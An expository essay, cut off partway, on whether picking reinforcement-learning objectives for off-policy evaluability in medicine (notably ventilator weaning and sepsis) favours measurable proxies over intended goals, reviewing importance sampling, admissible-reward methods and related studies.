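# Does choosing AI objectives for evaluability favour measurable but wrong goals?

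## What it means for an AI objective to be evaluable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions, usually in sequence, that maximise a quantity called its objective, or reward function. People choose the objective with an intended goal in mind, meaning whatever the designer or the people affected want, whether or not any record captures it. In medicine, education and finance, designers often cannot test a new system on real people and have only the records of earlier decisions to assess it. Some objectives are far easier to assess from such records than others, which gives designers a reason to prefer them that is separate from how well they match the intended goal. Acting on this reason may systematically favour objectives that are measurable but wrong.

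A hospital might want an AI system to advise on weaning, the process of getting patients off mechanical ventilators. In *Management and outcomes in women and men weaning from invasive mechanical ventilation*, Caldecott, Laffey and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,523 patients who entered weaning in an international study of 481 intensive care units. The median patient spent six or seven days on the ventilator, and between 22% and 23% died in hospital. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017) note that staying on the ventilator too long and coming off it too early are both associated with more complications, and that clinicians disagree about the best protocol.

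A hospital choosing an objective for an AI system that manages ventilation could penalise long ventilation, reintubation (having to put the breathing tube back in), or abnormal vital signs once the patient is breathing unaided. All three sound reasonable, but *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019) found that a test set of 3,883 past admissions held very different amounts of usable evidence about them: the equivalent of 2 patient records for duration, about 25 for reintubation and 113 for vital signs. A hospital that requires evidence before acting therefore has a strong reason to choose vital signs, even if it cares more about another outcome.

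A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the existing data, here the habits of doctors and nurses. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new policy would perform using data that a different policy produced. An objective is evaluable to the extent that this estimate is precise. Certifying a policy means giving a statistical guarantee, typically a lower confidence bound, about its performance on a stated objective.

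A proxy is a measured quantity that people use in place of the intended goal. In clinical trials, a proxy is called a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory value used in place of survival. Fidelity is how closely doing well on the objective tracks doing well on the intended goal. It is separate from precision. For example, a lower bound on a policy's vital-signs score does not give a lower bound on survival without separate evidence connecting the two.

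### Estimating a new policy's performance from old records

The records show what happened after the doctors' decisions, and the hospital wants to know what would have happened after the system's. The standard remedy is importance sampling, which reweights past cases by how likely the new policy was to act the same way. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain it for the treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the same steps work for ventilators:

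1. Go through one patient's record decision by decision. Each time, divide the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action by the probability that doctors would take it in that situation.
2. Multiply these ratios together over the whole record. The product is the patient's weight.
3. Multiply the patient's score on the chosen objective by the weight, and average over all patients.

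In symbols, with $\pi_e$ for the new policy, $\pi_b$ for the behaviour policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the situation and action at decision $t$, and $R_n$ for patient $n$'s score:

$$w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_nR_n$$

Suppose there is only one decision, whether to remove the tube. Doctors remove it from one in four patients of a certain kind, and the new policy would remove it from all of them. Each patient whose tube was removed then gets a weight of 4, to also represent the three who kept theirs, and those three get a weight of 0.

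Given enough records, this produces the right answer on two conditions. First, the records must include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes, which no statistical test can confirm. Second, they must include the actions the new policy would take, in the situations where it would take them. This second condition is called overlap, and *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives a short argument that it is necessary. If the old policy never took some action in some situation, the consequences of that action there will not appear in the data, however many more records the old policy generates.

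Overlap usually fails by degrees, and effective sample size measures the degree:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

Effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes it as the number of full-information examples that one can extract from the logged data. If 1,000 patients all have the same weight, the formula gives 1,000. If only ten patients have nonzero weights, nine with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 10, it gives 361/109, or about 3.3, because a single patient dominates the estimate. The formula doesn't include outcomes, so the objective affects effective sample size only through the policy that it leads to.

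Long sequences of decisions make this problem severe. Suppose there are 1,000 patients with 20 decisions each, and a deterministic policy, which picks a single action in every situation. If a doctor departed from that policy even once, the product contains a zero and the patient's whole record gets zero weight. If doctors match the policy with probability 0.8 at each decision, independently, a record has nonzero weight with probability 0.8^20 = 0.0115, which leaves about 12 of the 1,000 records. These all have the same weight, about 87, so the effective sample size is also about 12. With agreement of 0.95 per decision, about 358 records remain.

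If 22% of the remaining records end in death, a simple 95% margin of error on that rate is about 23 percentage points with 12 patients and about 4 with 358. A hospital could act on the estimate from 358 patients, but the estimate from 12 is consistent with the policy being either very good or very bad.

Real cases are similar. In the sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, of whom on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the policy their algorithm learned. Even under the deterministic policy closest to the doctors', which always takes their most common action, only 167 did. Records in that dataset averaged 13 decisions, so if that policy agreed with the doctors at a constant rate, the rate cannot have been much above 0.79 per decision, and assuming 0.8 is not pessimistic.

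The patients whose treatment matched the learned policy were also atypical, with an average stay of 3.7 four-hour intervals, against 13 in the full data. Under one estimator, a policy of never treating anyone appeared to perform best, because the patients whom doctors had left untreated were less ill to begin with.

The problem can also arise with far fewer than 20 decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for giving clot-preventing drugs after a stroke, with only two decisions per patient, and found an effective sample size of 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or roughly 94. Doctors had prescribed the most common of six treatments about 35 times as often as the rarest, so evaluating a policy that favours rare treatments means relying on the few patients who received them.

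Researchers call the exponential loss of overlap over a sequence the curse of horizon. *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes it as an inherent difficulty of the setting. Kallus and Uehara (2019) showed how to partly overcome it in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*. They proved that when the process changes over time in arbitrary ways, evaluation is feasible only for policies close to past practice. But if the present situation contains everything relevant to what happens next, and the rules of the process stay fixed, an analyst can evaluate quite different policies without needing whole histories to match. The 12-in-1,000 figure therefore applies to one common method. Better methods can improve on it, but they require stronger assumptions. Whether a few dozen measurements contain everything relevant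 about a ventilated patient is a medical question that an analyst cannot settle with the estimator.

### Recorded, detectable, or close to past practice

So far, "evaluable" has mostly meant that a policy overlaps with the data. People also use it to mean that the records contain an outcome, or that a change in the outcome would be statistically detectable. These three senses need separating because each favours a different kind of wrong objective.

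*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) lists the contents of a large hospital database: measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures, treatments and clinical notes. The list does not include a patient's quality of life after going home, although intensive care survivors, carers and clinicians have agreed that it should be one of six core outcomes in trials that aim to change how long people spend on ventilators.

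Research reviews have the same gap. Garegnani, Ivaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanical ventilation core outcome set uptake in Cochrane systematic reviews*, checked 36 reviews and review protocols on ventilated patients and found that 33 included mortality as an outcome but 10 included quality of life. *Effects on health-related quality of life of interventions affecting survival* likewise found that only a minority of the critical-care trials that showed an effect on mortality also reported quality of life. An AI objective that has to be based on existing records will tend to omit outcomes missing from those records.

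A recorded outcome can also reflect factors other than treatment. Rhee first used a reward based on patients' disability scores three months after a stroke, and the learned policy seemed to outperform the doctors. But those scores partly depend on how ill the patients were on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the part of the score that a model could predict from patients' condition before treatment, most of the apparent improvement disappeared, and the rest was not statistically significant.

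Detectability depends on how much an outcome changes, how soon it changes, and how noisy the measurements are. Almost every hospital record includes survival, but it is still a difficult objective to learn from because it is observed only once, at the end of a long series of decisions that might each have contributed. Technology companies have a similar problem when they test changes to their products. Their long-term measure, which they call a north star metric, is often noisy and slow to react. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) therefore describes sensitivity as the goal of a proxy.

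*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a metric's sensitivity from its directionality. Sensitivity is how readily the metric shows a statistically significant change, estimated as the share of past experiments in which it did. Directionality is how well the metric's movement agrees with the long-term movement of the north star metric. A designer who selects for sensitivity will drift towards metrics that move fast, but these may not move in the right direction. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a system rewarded only for hitting blood-pressure targets might use excessive doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and cause long-term harm.

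A faster outcome can also be the more faithful one. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced a mortality reward for ventilator settings with one that combines ventilator-free days and safe ranges for vital signs, which gives the algorithm a much denser signal. They justify the change partly on clinical grounds. Whether a patient dies depends heavily on the underlying disease, while time on the ventilator is more directly linked to how well staff set the machine, and large trials already use ventilator-free days as a main outcome. If they are right, the more detectable objective is also the better one for this task.

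The remaining sense of evaluability, overlap, favours policies that resemble what doctors already do. Gottesman and colleagues openly recommend such policies because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried", and they conclude in their later guidelines that reinforcement learning from data on doctors' decisions will be most reliable for refining existing practice. *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes the idea further by considering policies that deviate only slightly from the behaviour policy, which ensures good overlap.

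Yousuf and colleagues restricted their system to the 1,870 combinations of ventilator settings that occur in their data, out of 26,880 possible ones. They point out that clinicians avoid some of the rest because they are dangerous, which is a sound reason for this caution. But a combination can also be missing because nobody thought of trying it, and the data look the same in both cases. If the best available treatment is unusual, requiring overlap with the data counts against any objective that would lead to it.

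A designer can sometimes satisfy that demand without touching the objective. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* describes a system for treating low blood pressure that gives advice only where doctors had treated similar patients in several different ways. Its effective sample size was 771 with a reward based on blood pressure and 705 with one based on final survival, on a scale where current practice scored 1,000. The restriction on the policy did the work there, and survival could stay as the objective. (It also changes what the study estimates, and statisticians disagree about when that is acceptable.)

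An outcome can pass one of these tests and fail another. Hospitals log time on the ventilator by the hour, and it responds quickly to changes in weaning practice. Yet it was the objective that gave the weaning study an effective sample size of 2.

### Displacement, direction and harm

The statement that evaluability favours measurable but wrong goals can include up to three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. The first is that designers who are required to choose an evaluable objective pick one further from the intended goal than they would have picked otherwise. The second is that the error has a predictable direction. The third is that people end up worse off.

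Establishing displacement requires comparing the objectives designers choose from the same set with and without an evaluability requirement, using a measure of the goal that does not depend on either choice. Showing that a proxy is flawed is not enough, because designers also choose flawed proxies without that requirement. In a simulation, the researcher can write down the true goal and check the choices against it, but in a hospital somebody would have to ask patients what they want or follow them long enough to see how they fare. The dispute over mortality and ventilator-free days shows how hard this is outside a simulation, since the parties must agree on which objective is closer to the goal before they can say that anything has moved away from it.

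Showing that evaluability biases the choice of objectives in a particular direction requires many cases and a prediction made in advance, because random errors would also produce plenty of individual examples. The prediction has to specify which sense of "evaluable" it uses. In weaning patients from ventilators, different senses may even favour opposite errors. Prasad and colleagues report that clinicians tend to underestimate how ready patients are to come off the ventilator, so a preference for overlap with clinicians' practice should favour objectives that keep patients on it too long. A preference for quick, detectable results could instead favour counting days of ventilation, a measure that improves when the tube comes out sooner, whether or not the patient is ready. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns of a similar effect with length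 of stay, which can reward premature discharge.

Harm is the hardest of the three to establish, and it does not follow from the other two. A hospital that chose the more faithful objective and then had only 12 usable records might unknowingly deploy a policy worse than its current practice. The less faithful objective, with 358 usable records, might bring a modest but real improvement. It therefore matters whether "worse off" means worse than under current care or worse than under the policy the hospital turned down. A study that compares a new policy only with current care cannot show whether the rejected policy would have been better.

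Zhao argues that a good score on a historical dataset is not evidence that a policy will improve care, in part because clinicians may accept, alter or ignore a system's recommendations, so the policy patients experience depends on both the system and the clinicians. Zhao proposes that a system first run silently, making recommendations that nobody acts on, then move to limited use and then to controlled trials. To test whether the choice of objective causes harm, such a trial would need to assign patients to policies derived from different objectives and measure outcomes that patients care about, including any that none of the objectives contained.

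## Experiments that choose rewards by how well their policies can be evaluated

Most research on learning from past records takes the objective as given and searches for a policy that improves on current practice with high confidence. In their 2019 ventilator paper, Prasad and colleagues instead took the records as given and asked which objectives would allow a confident improvement. Their method gives unusually direct evidence on what an evaluability requirement leads to, because it deliberately selects objectives in a way that a cautious hospital might without noticing. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020) published a revised version, *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, in which many of the numbers differ, some by enough to affect the answer.

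### How the two tests work

Prasad and colleagues write every candidate objective as a weighted sum of features, which are measured aspects of a situation:

$$R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)=w_1\phi_1(s)+\dots+w_k\phi_k(s)$$

For a ventilated patient, the features $\phi$ could be a penalty for long ventilation and a penalty for abnormal vital signs. Choosing an objective then means choosing the weights $w$, which set how much each penalty counts. Their absolute values add up to 1, because doubling every weight would not change which policy is best.

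A policy's score is also a weighted sum, $w^\top\mu$. Here $\mu$ is the policy's feature expectations, the average total of each feature that patients would accumulate under it, with later amounts discounted. An analyst can estimate $\mu$ by importance sampling and then score the policy under any weights $w$.

The consistency test takes the best policy for a given $w$ and compares its score with the score of the clinicians, $w^\top\mu_b$, on the same objective. The 2019 version requires

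$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,w^\top\mu_b\;\le\;w^\top\mu\;\le\;\frac{1}{|1-\varepsilon|}\,w^\top\mu_b$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the policy may score anywhere from two-thirds of the clinicians' score to twice that score. An optimal policy cannot score below the clinicians on the objective it maximises, so in principle only the upper limit matters. The test therefore rejects objectives on which clinicians score far below the policy. At $\varepsilon=1$ the upper limit becomes infinite and the test rejects almost nothing. The 2020 version replaces $\varepsilon$ with a single ratio, $\Delta_c$, and neither score may exceed the other by more than that factor.

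The evaluability test requires the lower confidence bound on the policy's score to be close to the estimate itself:

$$V_{lb}\;\ge\;(1-\Delta)\,w^\top\hat\mu$$

If $\Delta=0.4$, the bound must be at least 60% of the estimate. (One equation in the 2019 version reverses this inequality, contradicting the paper's text, but the 2020 version corrects it.) The bound is the average minus a margin that grows with the spread of patients' reweighted scores and shrinks as the number of patients rises.

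Suppose there are two features, hours off the ventilator and hours with stable vital signs, and clinicians' patients average 20 and 30. With weights of 0.5 each, the clinicians score 25. An analyst estimates that the best policy for those weights would achieve 24 and 32, a score of 28, with lower bounds of 12 and 28, a score of 20. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, any score between 16.7 and 50 is consistent with the clinicians' score, and with $\Delta=0.4$ the lower bound must be at least 16.8, so the objective passes both tests. If all the weight is instead on hours off the ventilator, the best policy takes patients off much earlier and has an estimated score of 44, against the clinicians' 20. Few records resemble that policy, so its lower bound is 4. This objective fails both tests, because 44 is above the upper limit of 40 and 4 is below the required lower bound of 26.4.

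Passing the evaluability test is somewhat weaker than certifying a policy, because Prasad and colleagues drop one term of the confidence bound and let $\Delta$ absorb it. They also compute a margin of error for each feature separately and add the margins together. This is cautious, but it overstates the uncertainty of mixed objectives, since errors in different features partly cancel. If two features each have a margin of 10 and their errors are independent, an equal mixture has a real margin of about 7, but the test uses 10. The margin for a single-feature objective isn't inflated in this way, so the test favours simple objectives whatever the data contain.

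Prasad and colleagues call an objective admissible if it passes both tests. They also built a search procedure for designers to use when their first proposal fails. The search trains a policy on the proposed weights and checks it. A failed test yields a linear inequality that rules out part of the space of weights, and the search moves to whichever weights satisfy the inequality and are closest to the original proposal. It then adds random noise, trains again, and finally averages the weights from all rounds. The proof that the admissible weights form a convex set, with no holes or dents, assumes exactly optimal policies, but Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset allows only approximately optimal ones.

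### Recovering the reward behind the data

Prasad and colleagues first tried the method in simulations. In the simplest, an agent moved around a two-dimensional map and got more reward the closer it was to the top right corner. They trained an expert on that reward, made it sometimes move left for no reason, and recorded 1,000 of its journeys. When they made either test strict enough, only the true reward passed.

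With looser settings, the evaluability test favoured some wrong objectives over others. Objectives that favoured moving left got tighter lower bounds than those that favoured moving down, although both are equally wrong because the true reward weights both directions of the map equally. The data contained many leftward moves and hardly any downward ones, and the extra leftward moves were mistakes the researchers had put in. Anyone who knew about this corruption could have predicted the direction of the bias.

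The other three tasks were more complex. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to back up before it can climb a hill. In Acrobot, a two-part pendulum has to swing up to a given height. The third task simulated drug treatment for HIV. In each, Prasad and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and collected data from a noisy version of that expert. They then tried weights across the whole range and report that the admitted ones clustered near the true rewards, with positive weights on reaching the goal in the two control tasks and on white blood cells in the HIV task.

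This is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the data came from an expert trained on that same reward. It shows that the two tests can roughly recover the objective behind the data, which in these tasks was also the designer's objective. Testing what happens when those objectives differ would require training the expert on one reward, giving the designer another, and checking which one the admissible objectives resemble. The corrupted map is a small step towards such a test, and there the admissible objectives shifted towards the data.

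The HIV task is more interesting because its true reward has several parts. At each step the policy gives no treatment, one of two drugs, or both. The true reward penalises viral load, rewards white blood cells that target the virus, and penalises the burden of the drugs. Prasad and colleagues give the weights as [−0.1, 0.5, 0.4] in that order, but elsewhere they treat a negative third weight as the penalty on drugs, so the third weight should presumably be −0.4.

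To imitate a designer who puts evaluability first, they set $\varepsilon$ high and set $\Delta$ to the smallest value that admitted exactly three objectives. In the 2019 version $\varepsilon$ was 1, which made the consistency test so loose that the selection depended almost entirely on the evaluability test. The three objectives were [0, 1, 0], [0.4, 0.6, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. None of them gives any weight to drug burden. The first also gives no weight to viral load, and the other two give it a positive weight, which rewards higher viral loads.

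Prasad and colleagues do not comment on this, so the interpretation rests on the weights alone. The selected objectives seem to keep one prominent part of the goal and lose or reverse the rest, as a critic of evaluability would expect. The test's handicap for mixed objectives may have contributed. But odd weights do not always produce bad policies. One of the three objectives admitted for Mountain Car had a large negative weight on velocity, which Prasad and colleagues plausibly explain as encouragement to back up first. Similarly, a policy rewarded only for white blood cells would still have to fight the virus. They do not report how the policies trained on the three HIV objectives scored on the true reward, so the harm to simulated patients is unknown.

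The result also changed in the 2020 version, where the three admitted objectives are [0, 0.4, 0.6], [−0.6, 0.2, 0.2] and [−0.2, 0.4, −0.4]. Exactly one of these matches the true reward in every sign, whichever sign is correct for drug burden. The text still describes the exercise as putting evaluability first, with only a loose consistency requirement. But $\Delta_c$ is 1.20, which allows a policy to score at most 20% above the expert data, and the caption describes a small $\Delta_c$. The later version may therefore show what happens when consistency is strict. The paper's most striking sign of displacement is a set of three weight vectors from one simulator, and it is absent from the revised version.

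The search for the nearest admissible objective gave a more favourable result. A designer who knows which terms are good and bad, but not how much they matter, might start from weights of equal size, [−1/3, 1/3, −1/3]. After twenty rounds, the search reached [−0.11, 0.57, −0.32]. If the true third weight is −0.4, this reduces the straight-line distance to the true weights from 0.29 to 0.11. Starting from white blood cells alone, [0, 1, 0], the search reached [−0.14, 0.83, −0.04], which restores small penalties for the virus and the drugs. Both versions of the paper report the same end points.

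The 2019 search is hard to reconcile with the 2019 list, though. Prasad and colleagues used the same thresholds for both, and [0, 1, 0] was already admissible under them, so the search did not need to move it. The end point from equal weights is also not close to any of the three admitted objectives. The random noise and the averaging could explain both discrepancies, since an average of approximate solutions does not have to be admissible. The movement towards the truth is encouraging, but how much of it the evaluability test caused is unclear.

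### Weaning patients from ventilators

For the real application, Prasad and colleagues used 6,883 intensive care admissions of patients who were successfully discharged from the hospital after ventilation. The objective could not include death, because every patient in the data had survived. Including only survivors also removed any weaning decisions that ended in death, so risky decisions may look safer in these records than they were.

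Every hour, the policy decides whether the patient should be on the ventilator. The objective combines penalties for time on the ventilator, reintubation and abnormal vital signs. The time penalty is meant to start after 48 hours. Prasad and colleagues wanted to discourage prolonged ventilation, which clinicians' caution tends to cause, without encouraging premature weaning.

In the 2019 version, the admitted objectives cluster at large weights on the penalty for instability off the ventilator. A patient who is still on the ventilator cannot incur this penalty, so the simplest way for a policy to avoid it is to wean late. In the 2020 version, the objectives cluster instead at large negative weights on the duration penalty. These weights turn the penalty into a bonus for keeping patients on the ventilator, the opposite of what the designers wanted. The sign is somewhat uncertain, because the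 formula printed for this feature gives a bonus for the first 48 hours and nothing afterwards, which does not match the feature's description. Both versions conclude that the admitted objectives favour conservative weaning, and the 2020 version adds that this bias is to be expected from past clinical behaviour.

Prasad and colleagues then ran the search from four simple starting points and measured effective sample size before and after.

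| Starting objective | 2019 version | 2020 version | Final weights in 2020 (duration, reintubation, instability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration only | 2.0 → 13.3 | 8 → 14 | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Reintubation only | 24.6 → 32.7 | 304 → 352 | −0.07, 0.77, 0.16 |
| Instability only | 113.1 → 119.1 | 32 → 37 | 0.15, −0.21, 0.66 |
| Equal weights | 79.9 → 95.6 | 16 → 33 | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 |

The search raised effective sample size every time, but the objective that was easiest to evaluate differed between the two versions. In 2019 it was instability, by a wide margin. In 2020 it was reintubation, with almost ten times the effective sample size of instability. A hospital that chose its objective by evaluability would have chosen differently depending on which version it read, although the patients and the three penalties were the same. Prasad and colleagues do not explain the change. One possible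 cause is that the 2020 version defines the importance weight as a product over all decisions so far, while the 2019 version defines it as the ratio for a single decision. Duration alone ranks last in both versions, which is fairly solid evidence that the records can hardly support that objective.

The gains were also small in absolute terms. For duration, the 2019 search multiplied the effective sample size by more than six, but only to 13 patients out of 3,883, which is still far too few to support a decision. For instability, the gain was about five or six patients in either version, and the final objective had a negative weight on the reintubation penalty, −0.06 in 2019 and −0.21 in 2020. Taken literally, that objective rewards taking patients off the ventilator when they will later need the tube back. A designer who inspected the weights would presumably notice this, and inspecting them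 is easy with only three features.

### A missing constraint or a cautious habit

Prasad and colleagues give a reasonable argument for each test. The argument for evaluability is the familiar one that hospitals should not try an unchecked policy on patients. The consistency test is meant to catch what designers forget. The clinicians in the data are biased but reasonable, so if an objective leads to behaviour very unlike theirs, the designer most likely left something out. Prasad and colleagues do not assume that the clinicians are optimal, and they describe the consistency test as a set of guardrails that allow gradual improvement.

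Designers do leave things out. When Gottesman and colleagues let a system control only intubation, it intubated noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could give. The excess disappeared once it could also give fluids and vasopressors. In another experiment, their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm inferred that something rarely tried might be better. In both cases, a large departure from clinical practice was a sign of a mistake.

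An evaluability test alone might not catch a mistake like the second one, because never treating anyone can look good in sepsis records. Untreated patients were less ill, and *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) also points out that the records of treated patients who died get almost no weight, so most of the negative rewards vanish from the average. Comparing the policy with clinical practice would expose the problem immediately.

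The designer may be right to depart from practice, but the records cannot show it. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), which defends a system for treating sepsis, concedes that little can be inferred where the system and the clinicians disagree, whichever of them decided better. Suppose clinicians wean patients a day too late. An objective that corrects this will lead to a policy that disagrees with them in exactly the situations that matter. The objective can then fail both tests because it corrects their mistake, since few records will match its policy and the clinicians will score badly on it.

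Whether the method corrects an omission or entrenches caution depends on the designer's initial objective. Penalising duration alone ignores every risk of weaning early. The search added modest penalties for reintubation and instability and kept most of the weight on duration, which looks like a correction. But a designer who has already accounted for those risks, and deliberately wants patients off the ventilator sooner than is customary, gains nothing from being moved towards the cluster of conservative objectives. Finding out whether patients are ready earlier would require other methods.

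It is also unclear which of the two tests caused the conservatism. Prasad and colleagues report that the consistent and evaluable sets overlap substantially in the ventilator data, but they do not show which objectives each test rejected. The tests can give different results when clinicians' practices differ. If some doctors wean early, the records contain evidence about early weaning even though the average doctor is cautious, so an objective that favours it may be evaluable but inconsistent with average practice. Prasad and colleagues suggest giving more weight to better clinicians, so that a policy could learn from them rather than from the average.

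In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) design policies to stay close to existing practice. They fit a decision tree that predicts which treatment clinicians will choose for each kind of patient, and build the new policy from its predictions. In the simplest version, the policy always gives the most common treatment for that kind of patient. If too few records match this policy, they let it choose among the $k$ most common treatments in proportion to how often clinicians use them. As $k$ rises, the policy becomes more like current practice and its effective sample size grows.

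The objective has very little influence on these policies. The simplest version depends only on what clinicians usually do, and the objective is used only to score the result. Another version picks the treatment with the best average outcome among the $k$ most common, so the objective can affect which common treatment is chosen but can never lead to a rare one. For rheumatoid arthritis, the most important predictor in much of a standard tree was the patient's previous treatment.

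Even so, Matsson and colleagues estimate that such policies do better on average than current practice for both rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, while their estimates for policies from reinforcement learning were too variable to be of much use. Standardising care around common choices may help if some of the variation between doctors is error. Matsson and colleagues promise only policies that others can check, not an improvement in care. That may still be a good choice for a hospital whose alternative is a policy it can't verify. But if all doctors weaned patients too late, such a method could not discover it.

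### Scoring rewards against survival

A designer could also select rewards with an explicit check on fidelity. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, do something like this with a system, medR, in which a large language model writes many candidate reward functions as computer code. The system scores each candidate on past patient records in three ways:

- **Survival** is the correlation between a patient's total reward and a score for how the patient actually fared, based on survival and on organ function staying near its level at admission.
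- **Confidence** is high when a reward function gives less credit to patients whose measurements were out of date.
- **Competence** is the correlation between reward and efficient treatment, meaning improvement in the patient's condition minus a cost for the dose.

The system discards any candidate that another beats on all three measures, then picks the remaining one closest to the best possible score on each. Xu and colleagues tried it on 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 receiving continuous dialysis.

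The confidence score reflects how recent the measurements are, rather than evaluability as overlap, so a reward could do well on it and still lead to a policy that no clinician has ever followed. It still favours what the hospital measures well, and Xu and colleagues found one case where this conflicted with survival. In the dialysis task, a simpler variant of the system scored higher than the full version on confidence (0.70 against 0.66) but lower on survival (0.52 against 0.60). In the other two tasks, the full version beat all its simpler variants on all three scores, so the conflict is not inevitable.

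Xu and colleagues argue, much as Yousuf and colleagues did for ventilator settings, that survival depends too heavily on how ill patients were to be a good training signal. They therefore reward physiological stability at each step and use survival only to judge whether the reward is any good. This is a sensible way to take account of a goal that is hard to learn from directly. But a reward can correlate with survival simply because healthier patients have better vital signs, so the correlation doesn't show that a policy that improves vital signs will save lives.

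Their tests of the resulting policies do not settle this. One test measures how often a policy agrees with clinicians on patients who survived, which favours current practice. The other uses importance sampling to estimate how each policy scores on a reward written by another language model, so it measures neither deaths nor anything the patients reported. On this estimate, the sepsis clinicians scored −54.5 and medR's policy scored −12.4. A policy trained on a standard severity score reached −13.1, and its confidence interval overlaps with that of medR's policy.

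The records may also be inadequate for estimates this precise. The sepsis policy makes a decision every hour, and it chose the same combination of drugs as the clinicians about 28% of the time. If it always picks a single action, and agreement at each hour is independent, it would match a patient's record for ten hours in a row about three times in a million. So a method can use confidence as one criterion for choosing a reward and still produce policies that are very hard to evaluate.

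### When the data matter more than the reward

All of this assumes that the choice of reward strongly affects the policy. That is sometimes untrue in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns only from a fixed dataset. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed.

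One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward as fast as possible without falling. On one dataset, the policies that produced the data averaged 44 points, on a scale where an expert gets about 100. An algorithm called ATAC scored 85 when it learned from the true reward. It scored higher with each of the wrong rewards: 94 with zero reward, 92 with random reward and 92 with the reversed reward, which penalised hopping well.

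Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimistic algorithms combined with helpfully biased data. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assume the worst about anything the data do not cover. An agent trained this way learns to stay where it has data, a tendency they call a survival instinct. The data, in turn, often have a helpful bias. Recordings end when the robot falls, so the long ones show a robot that stayed up, and in this dataset the robot also got further in the longer recordings. An agent that only tries to stay within the data will therefore hop reasonably well. Li and colleagues prove that under these conditions a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a nearly optimal policy from any reward in a given class, even if that class excludes the true reward.

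The effect depends heavily on the data. When the recordings came from a diverse mixture of policies, ATAC scored 101 with the true reward and between 48 and 77 with the wrong ones. On a dataset of mediocre and expert behaviour from a running task, where every recording had the same length, it scored 92 with the true reward and between 41 and 46 with the wrong ones, well below the data's average of 64. Less pessimistic algorithms often failed. For each dataset and reward, Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism that gave each algorithm the best true score. The agents with wrong rewards therefore had some indirect help from the true reward, which a hospital could not provide.

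If these results carry over to medicine, choosing a measurable but wrong objective may do less damage than expected, provided that the algorithm stays close to the records and the records show good care. The results also suggest that the admitted objectives in the simulated tasks looked sensible partly because a competent expert had produced the data. But the condition is hard to meet, because hospitals need varied records to evaluate unusual policies, and Li and colleagues found that a wrong reward does the most harm when records are varied. Requiring evaluability therefore leaves few objectives to choose from when records are narrow and the choice may matter little, but more when records are varied and a bad choice does more harm.

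The same mechanism weakens good objectives. Li and colleagues warn that if the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, even the right reward will not produce the right behaviour, and relabelling the data with a different reward does not easily fix this. For example, if past clinicians kept patients on ventilators too long, a pessimistic algorithm that stays close to their recorded decisions could also wean patients too late, even if the hospital chose an objective that exactly matched its goals.

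## Formal results on the cost of demanding evaluability

The ventilator and robot results come from particular datasets, so they cannot show whether demanding evaluability has a downside in general. A few mathematical results are relevant to that question. The most direct one is about choosing policies, but its proof extends to objectives.

### Policies trained to be easy to evaluate

Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to earn a high return, meaning the total reward it collects, and also to make that return easy to predict. They compare the idea to a driving test, which gauges general ability from a few scenarios. Their objective is

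$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\big(V_\pi(s)-\hat V_\pi(s)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average return, $V_\pi(s)$ is its true expected return from a starting situation $s$, and $\hat V_\pi(s)$ is an evaluator's estimate of that return. The weight on errors in the estimate is $\beta$, and when $\beta=0$ the objective is that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

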